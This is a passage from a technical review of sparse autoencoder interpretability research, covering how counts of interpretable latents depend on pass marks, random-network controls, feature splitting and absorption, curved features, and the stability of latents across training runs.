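| Pass mark | Latents that pass, out of five | Latents that pass, out of 1,024 | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 819 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 614 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 410 | 0.8 |

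With a mark of 0.3, there are more interpretable latents than dimensions, but with a mark of 0.5 there are fewer. Five latents are far too few to estimate the real proportions, but the example shows that changing the mark can change the answer even when the network, dictionary and scores stay the same.

The problem matters because many latents are neither very clear nor meaningless. In the intruder test, a third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, which leaves about half in between. Some of these are clear only when strongly active, and others respond to a recognisable concept along with some unrelated text. People can reasonably disagree about whether to count them as interpretable.

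Measurement error also moves latents across the pass mark. If a judge's true accuracy on a latent is 75% and the test has 15 questions, the latent has about a 24% chance of scoring above 80%. The same pass mark also means different things on different tests. A score of 0.5 is chance level in detection, well above chance in the intruder test, and a moderate correlation in simulation. Two counts of "interpretable latents" are comparable only if they use the same test, the same kind of text and the same pass mark.

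## Checking the count against random networks and random dictionaries

A latent can pass an interpretability test without reflecting anything the network learned. Text itself has patterns, and an SAE with tens of thousands of latents may find some of them in any vectors computed from text. Researchers can check for this by replacing either the trained network or the learned dictionary with a random one. If this yields just as many interpretable latents, the count is poor evidence about what the network learned.

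### Networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Each shuffled matrix holds the same numbers, so any difference in the latents must come from how training had arranged those numbers. Most latents of the shuffled network either responded to a single token or made no sense to a reader. The single-token latents probably explain why the shuffled network's latents had a higher median automated score than the trained network's, since "responds to this one word" is easy to write and apply as a description.

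Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger version of this test. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix
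- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that the same word has a different vector each time.

The last version was a control to show that the test could give low scores. A language model scored 100 latents from each SAE with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the last version scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one.

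Heap and colleagues therefore suggest that size explains why their result differs from that of the one-layer study. In their account, the one-layer study's automated scores did separate the trained network from the random one, but the shuffled network's higher median doesn't fit that account. The two studies agree more than this suggests, because in both, an untrained network could get good automated scores and its latents were simpler.

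Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with entropy, which is higher when a latent's activity is spread over more tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

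Random networks would be expected to have such latents, because a token's embedding is always the same vector and random weights turn the same vector into the same output. More generally, suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of values, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse values along new directions, and an SAE could learn those directions instead. Heap and colleagues also found that a random two-layer network made even pure noise easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

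The residual stream of the smallest Pythia model has 512 dimensions, and its SAEs had 32,768 latents, or 64 per dimension. Pythia models distinguish about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE could in principle fill its whole dictionary with interpretable single-token latents even if the network had learned nothing. Those latents would be accurate, because a random network does represent which token it has received. If a decoder can recover the token from overlapping directions, that is superposition by the usual definition. The random-network control is therefore evidence about whether features are learned, not about whether the network represents them.

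There are two reasons not to take the result further than this. First, Heap and colleagues mention that in earlier work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its words are already sparse and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input. Second, a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* relays replies from Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who considered the result valid but thought the scoring method partly explained it.

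### Dictionaries of nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, and compared each with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In the second, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions were fixed.

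Three of their tests matter most here. The first measures explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. In the probing test, a classifier uses the single latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the edit makes the intended change and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

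These are the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sampling the fixed decoder's directions to match the spread of the real activations raised its first two scores to 0.57 and 0.69. On automated interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5, the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the SAE kept near its random starting point averaged 0.88.

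Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That conclusion is sound, but fully trained SAEs still did significantly better than random dictionaries in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

Some of the near ties also arise because the tests are insensitive. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on the editing test because it leaves all the other facts alone. On the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one restricted SAE with no explained variance and chance-level probing still scored 0.485. The editing test could hardly have shown a difference on those layers. This fits with Chanin's finding that several benchmarks do a poor job of separating better SAEs from worse ones.

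The tie in interpretability scores is easier to explain, because the score doesn't depend on decoder directions and the SAE that scored 0.88 had a fully trained encoder. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The decoder that stayed near its random start could learn more than that description suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out a close match, but not a partial match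 far better than chance.

Their own results suggest the partial match matters. The editing score was 0.56 with no learned part, 0.68 when they required a cosine of at least 0.95, which limits the learned part to at most 0.31, and 0.72 with no restriction. A small learned part therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

This control is relevant when "feature" means a direction, as in the additive model. A latent can be active on the right text and have useful effects even if its decoder direction is mostly random. Such a latent may still be evidence of a feature, but its decoder direction is a poor estimate of the feature's direction.

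Korznikov and colleagues also tested directly whether SAEs recover known features, using synthetic activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. So a dictionary can have the right number of latents and still match fewer than 300 of the 3,200 features.

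This test is demanding because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference typically changes a reading by about 0.45, compared with 0.20 in 512 dimensions. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the test isn't impossible. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

### Do useful latents answer the criticism?

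Another criticism of SAEs concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering two Gemma models and for detecting concepts in text. SAEs did worse than simpler methods on both tasks, and prompting was the most reliable way to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs because it used poor labels for the latents. They labelled latents with the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They then discarded latents with little expected effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench*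 used one strength for all.

With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. This is good evidence that some latents control the concept in their label. However, Jørgensen and Hansen were answering *AxBench*, and their result does not settle the question about random dictionaries. The 50 best matches from a large dictionary are not typical latents, and some latents from a restricted SAE might pass the same selection. Researchers could test this by running the whole procedure on one of Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs.

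### Limiting chance discoveries with knockoffs

Large dictionaries also make chance associations likely. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a link to some property at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 will pass even if none of them has any link to it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits the share of such false discoveries with the knockoff method from statistics. It has four steps:

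1. Generate a fake partner, or knockoff, for each latent. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents, but the procedure that generates them never uses the property's labels.
2. Train one classifier to predict the property from the real latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real latent's weight. The difference is W.
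4. Choose a threshold t and keep the latents with W of at least t.

A latent with no link to the property should help the classifier no more than its knockoff does, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many false discoveries have W at or above t. The method sets the threshold at the smallest t for which this number plus one is at most 10% of the number of latents kept.

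Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 latents, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The method needs more examples than latents, so he tested only the 512 most active latents. Of these, 129 passed at a threshold of 0.158. The way the threshold is calculated implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't establish that the rest are noise or spurious, because even a latent that detected Arabic script perfectly would fail a test about film reviews. The method also limits false discoveries among the latents it keeps, but not how many real links it misses. For example, if three latents carry the same information about sentiment, the classifier may give most of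 the weight to one, and the method may miss the other two.

The 10% guarantee also requires the knockoffs to have the right joint distribution with the real latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, but sparse latents are often exactly zero. The 129 is best read as a count of latents that help predict one named property. The 25% can't be generalized to the other 32,256 latents, which are less active and which he did not test.

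### Changing a latent and measuring the output

The knockoff method finds associations, so it cannot show whether the network uses a latent. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features, from the claim that a feature is present in the activations up to the claim that it explains the network's computation. Claims near the top require an intervention, in which a researcher removes the latent's contribution or fixes it at some value, runs the rest of the network, and measures the change in the output.

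Bricken and colleagues used such tests to check that the Arabic-script latent played a role in the network and didn't just reflect a pattern in the text. Changing activations along an arbitrary direction can also change the output, so the latent's effect has to be compared with those from random dictionaries. The effect has to be specific to the latent's supposed meaning and larger than a comparable random direction would produce.

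Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on his toy model that kept 22 features in eight dimensions. He matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction and counted the feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. To measure specificity, he gave the model inputs with only that feature active, set the matching latent to zero, and divided the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. In a second test, he turned the latent on when the feature was absent.

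For the better SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, and the median specificity was 134. But two of the 22 matching latents did not activate on any of 500 inputs that contained their feature, so removing them did nothing. Bal calls such matches causally inert. These two latents had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 with their features, so an almost perfect geometric match did not guarantee any effect. In a worse SAE, which allowed 13 active latents instead of four, three of 18 recovered features had inert matches.

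The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for inert features, up to 77% of those that passed the recovery test. That figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the worse SAE's 22 matches were inert. But Bal reports a cosine above 0.90 for only one of those 17, so most of them had not passed the recovery test.

All five inert matches in the later run's two SAEs occurred because the toy model had placed some features in opposite pairs, which share one dimension. In these cases, the SAE learned one latent for the shared dimension, pointing towards one of the two features. A latent's value cannot be negative, so it was active for that feature and never for the other. If Bal had kept the sign of the cosine, it would have been about −1 for the other feature, and the latent could not have counted as recovering it. The problem is therefore easier to avoid than Bal suggests, but it does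 affect a count, since only 20 different latents matched the 22 features in the better SAE.

The opposite pairs also show that a count of "causal" latents depends on which causal test the researcher runs. Removing the latent had no effect on the second feature, because the latent was already at zero. But when Bal forced the same latent to a negative value, the second feature's output rose, with specificities between 143 and 310. A researcher could therefore use the latent to control the second feature but not to monitor it.

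Bal then tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. He had to estimate each concept's direction from eight prompts about it and eight that weren't, and he lowered the recovery threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a latent that passed, and one of those seven latents was inert. That is 14%, but with so few latents the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%.

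The other GPT-2 results were also weak. The median specificity for removal was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3. That interval includes 1, which would mean that removing a latent affected its own concept no more than the others, so the test could not establish that these latents had specific effects. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something that all eight sets of prompts shared, or the estimated directions may be poor.

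## How the count changes with the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary nearly always has more live latents than a smaller one. Some of the additional latents may represent features that the smaller dictionary missed. Others may be narrower versions or combinations of the smaller dictionary's latents, and these do not necessarily add to the number of features.

### Base64 text at three dictionary sizes

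In the one-layer model with 512 neurons, the dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together cover roughly the same text. One responds mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more. This replacement of one latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting.

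The three latents correspond to real differences between inputs. The digit latent promotes much the same next tokens as the letter latent, but gives digits lower scores. This makes sense because neighbouring digits are normally merged into one token, so a digit token is rarely followed by another. The latent for encoded text was harder to interpret, and the researchers had not been looking for the distinction it captures. They noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and then found that the examples that activated it most strongly contained strings that decode to readable text, while those for the other two latents did not.

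Latents tend to become narrower as the dictionary grows, but they can also merge, so splitting doesn't always follow a simple tree. For example, a larger dictionary replaces the general latent for "the" in mathematical writing with one for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". As with other latents for a token in context, these predictions don't show whether the model or the SAE combined the word with its subject.

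The one-layer study conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. If so, feature splitting would bring the count closer to the true number. It also allowed that there may be no correct number.

Features can split even when the data contains no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Only two features generated the data, but a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

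### Sorting new latents from finer ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to tell new information from finer descriptions of old information. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions. As the dictionaries grew, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

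Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary's error falls, the latent is "novel": it supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice. For example, if an activation vector contains one unit of a feature and a latent already supplies 0.9 of it, a second latent that also supplies 0.9 brings the total to 1.8. They call such duplicates reconstruction latents.

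There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so as a shortcut the researchers classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were novel and 879 resembled one in the smaller dictionary. One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

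The dictionary gained 768 latents at this step and 657 were novel, so by this measure most of the growth was new information. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller dictionary's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

The figure of 657 depends on the cutoff. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities vary continuously, with no gap between the two groups. Leask and colleagues had to lower the cutoff to 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B. Even two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, trained from different random starts, differed by about 6% with a cutoff of 0.7.

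The researchers also replaced groups of similar latents in the smaller dictionary with their finer counterparts from the larger one. This usually made the description sparser, with fewer latents active. The paper's main text says that the replacement also improves reconstruction on average, but an appendix says that it generally increases the error.

Whether extra latents separate anything useful can also depend on the model. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught several models facts about invented authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time by suppressing the latents that were more active on that author than on the others. They divided the damage to the target facts by the damage to the rest. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents, this ratio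 rose from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large but fell from 2.3 to 2.0 in GPT-2 Small. The extra latents had not separated the authors in the small model, where nearly all of the largest dictionary's latents most specific to the target author were also active on other authors.

### Six latents or nine

Some latents in a larger dictionary each resemble several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they are combinations of the smaller dictionary's latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it uses two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it describes the blue square with one latent.

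The sparsity penalty favours nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, over six separate ones, just as it favours one latent for "the" in physics over separate ones for "the" and "physics". The count rises from six to nine even though the network still represents three colours and three shapes. If the network learned a fourth colour, the count would rise by one with separate latents and by three with combined ones.

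The "blue square" direction is a mixture of "blue" and "square", so a second dictionary trained on the nine combined directions could recover the original six. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

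A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test these decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a similarly small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

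This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share parts, but not that 49,152 latents reduce to 2,304 features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include what distinguishes the Einstein latent from one for another famous German scientist whose name begins with E, such as Paul Ehrlich. The network could have a feature for Einstein that lies near the features for scientists and Germany. As Shi and colleagues note, the meta-SAE was fitted to the decoder's weights, with no test of when the parts are active or what changing them does.

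Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They leave open whether such a list exists.

### General latents with gaps

Splitting can also affect general latents that seem to survive. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to female names. If another latent responds only to "Lily", training will probably turn the general latent into one for "female names except Lily". This is called feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's role.

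The main study of absorption, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), used the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In its central example, from Gemma 2 2B and summarised by Shi and colleagues, one latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of S-words that the latent detects with the share of its activations that are on S-words.) But it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction.

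Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. When the researchers took only the "starts with S" component out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had this effect. The model therefore still represented the fact that "short" begins with S, but the dictionary had moved that information into the "short" latent.

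The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and both have a value of 1 on the word "short". Two latents that each track one feature then incur a penalty of 2λ. If the general latent instead reads the "starts with S" direction minus the "short" direction, its value is still 1 on "sun" but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". If the specific latent's direction includes both features, that latent can reconstruct the vector alone with a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favors the gap.

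The directions in this example don't overlap, so absorption doesn't require superposition. Absorption also need not change the number of latents. The example has two features and two latents, but neither latent's activity quite matches its name.

In the wider study, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Adjusting the settings helped only partly, and no dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection identified first letters as well as a simple linear probe. The rates depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand. The tests on trained models cover only spelling, so absorption could be more or less common for other kinds of features.

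### Why splitting may never stop

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that these effects follow from the training objective. Suppose one feature is "dog" and another is "labrador", which is present only when "dog" is. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty cannot keep such a pair as two separate latents unless their directions align completely. Training has to make the latents mutually exclusive, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by reducing it to "dogs that are not labradors". A missing general "dog" latent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the feature.

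Dorrell checked 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no violations. Violations appeared when the same dictionary was applied to French text. There, a normally rare latent for French loan words was active almost everywhere, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active.

The same theory predicts that splitting continues as long as more latents are available. Representing a vector with one latent that points straight at it incurs a smaller penalty than combining two that point in different directions, so when latents are plentiful, adding one that points at the data always reduces the penalty. With enough latents, every distinct direction in the training data, measured from the dictionary's bias, can have its own, except that vectors very close to the bias need none. The number of latents then depends on the data set and the penalty.

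Some data reach this limit with a small dictionary. If all the vectors lie along one line, at most two latents are useful, one for each direction. Even then the count can be too high, because a single quantity that is active more than half the time gets two latents.

### The case for a fixed set of features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there is a definite list of features to find. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most K features, which they call atoms, from a fixed list, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer entries in total needs at least 2K of them on some inputs.

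They use vocabulary as an analogy. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word, such as "nosidewalk", so using "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start would have taken no more words.

The "recovery principle" extends this to dictionaries that are too small. Such a dictionary should still learn real features, starting with the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should keep them and add rarer ones. This holds only if the number of active latents suits the data. The proven guarantee is also weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, so making the dictionary 32 times as large raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more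 features than the guarantee.

Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they matched latents by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

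This is strong evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries replace everything in smaller ones. It is also compatible with the stitching results, since a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents and add many new ones. But three details limit what it implies for a count:

- The cutoff is lenient. "Blue" has a cosine of 0.71 with an equal mixture of "blue" and "square", so a direction could count as persistent after it had become part of a combination. Matching by activity is a better guard against this, and gives lower figures.
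- The persistent directions are a small part of the largest dictionary. About 3,000 of them make up just over 2% of its 131,072 latents, and the test says nothing about the rest.
- The models' vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, and at this dictionary size each has fewer persistent directions than dimensions. These directions alone therefore wouldn't demonstrate superposition.

Larger dictionaries can also separate meanings that a smaller one mixed together. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for these, so in this case splitting brings the count closer to the number of features.

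More surprisingly, the theory predicts that general latents lost through splitting should come back as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues give the example of a network with features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the dictionary learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. In the two-latent case, the dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features, so splitting can make a count too low as well as too high.

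They found this pattern for words beginning with "a". The table gives the share of examples with each two-letter beginning on which the best latent for "a" was active:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" now accounted for most of the examples. At 131,072, the dictionary contained both the specific latents and the general one.

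However, the researchers also changed the number of active latents allowed per text, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from forcing the dictionary to be too sparse. This fits the pet example, because describing a dog takes two active latents if "pet" and "dog" are separate, but only one if they are combined as "pet plus dog".

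It also helps explain why Dorrell reaches the opposite prediction. Combining features always reduces an L1 penalty, but Peng and colleagues used TopK, which does not penalize a second active latent as long as the total stays within the limit. They compared when latents were active and found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in one of their largest dictionaries. Their criterion differs from Dorrell's, but it is hard to see how so many pairs could persist under an L1 penalty.

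The results don't yet extend to the layers that most other counts come from. An embedding model's final vector summarises a whole text, whereas a residual stream or an MLP layer holds a vector for each token that later layers use. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next step.

### Features that are curves or surfaces

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction. If a feature is a curve or a surface, a dictionary can cover it with any number of latents, and no finite number is the right one.

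The best-known example is the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found by looking for groups of related SAE latents. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. According to Shi and colleagues, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing all of them, so the circle affects the output, at least in those two models.

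Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) With 4, 8 or 24 latents, the SAE spread them around the circle so that each latent was active on its own arc.

A point on the circle halfway between two neighbouring latents needs some of both, and the two values add up to less as the latents get closer together. The total is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so each extra latent can lower the penalty a little further. In the experiment, the loss levelled off after dozens of latents for the circle and at least 10,000 for some higher-dimensional spheres.

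Tiling can also happen without a penalty on latent values. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable when the error must be low and a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active on it at once. On a circle, for instance, keeping the squared error below 1% everywhere takes 32 latents if only one can be active at a time, but four latents give no error if two can be active. The paper proposes grouping the latents and penalising the number of active groups, so that several latents can describe one feature together.

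Tiling a common curve could also use up latents that might have gone to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model how N latents are divided among features. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. The number of features found then grows in proportion to N if α is smaller than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature absorbed so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

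Nobody knows which case applies to real networks. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from the slopes at which latent frequencies fall in Gemma Scope dictionaries, which they measured as −0.57 and −0.74. But under their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, which the model does not allow. The estimate therefore can't show that real dictionaries are in the bad case.

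More encouragingly, they also found that the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, as they would if a feature can be weak or strong. A circle, which spans two dimensions, would then take about four latents. The benefit probably stops because a latent with a fixed threshold covers a different arc at each distance. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent is active within 26 degrees of its direction for points at distance 1, but within 63 degrees for points at distance 2.

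Evidence from trained language models is mixed. If a dictionary had tiled a curve finely, many latents would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues saw few such latents in Gemma Scope, and in one dictionary where they examined the closest pairs, each of those latents had a dead neighbour. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that latents act as local detectors for regions of curves such as the days of the week. In those tests, on Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstruction of a curve kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the curve occupies, as Shi and colleagues report. Latents therefore seem to tile curves coarsely, but these studies don't establish that the tiling continues without limit as dictionaries grow.

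The curves may also come from correlated one-dimensional features, which would make a finite count possible. Peng and colleagues show that such features can produce curves even when their directions are unrelated. In their embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced the curved patterns for dates and colours.

### What each view predicts

The views agree that a larger dictionary will usually have more live latents, so growth in that number can't decide between them. They differ on what happens to the old latents and where the growth ends:

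| View | Old latents | New latents | Where the growth ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of features | The common ones stay, and lost general ones return | Rarer features | At the length of the list |
| Splitting driven by the sparsity penalty | General ones break up or develop gaps | Narrower categories and combinations | At one latent per distinct direction in the data |
| Curved features | Their arcs shrink as neighbours are added | More tiles on the same curves, along with some rarer features | Nowhere in particular, unless tiling stops early |

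The same dictionary could show all three patterns for different features. "Make sure" looks like a feature that the smaller dictionary missed, "blue square" would be a combination, and the weekday latents may be tiles.

The most direct test would be to train dictionaries of increasing size on the residual stream of an ordinary language model, with no L1 penalty and a high, fixed limit on active latents. If the fixed-list view is right, general latents should survive at every size, and each new latent should be about as far from its neighbours as the old ones were. The number of distinct live latents should also eventually stop growing. Peng and colleagues have seen general latents survive in embedding models, but they have not established where the list ends, even with their largest dictionaries.

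## Whether a second run finds the same features

If a latent corresponds to a feature of the network, an SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start should learn a very similar latent. To test this, researchers need a rule for when latents from two runs match, and the share that match depends partly on that rule.

### Matching latents between runs

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 17 in one run doesn't correspond to latent 17 in another. Researchers usually compare latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They can also run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the latents' activations. They then either pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, which allows several latents to have the same partner, or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A pair counts as a match if its similarity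 reaches a threshold, most often 0.7.

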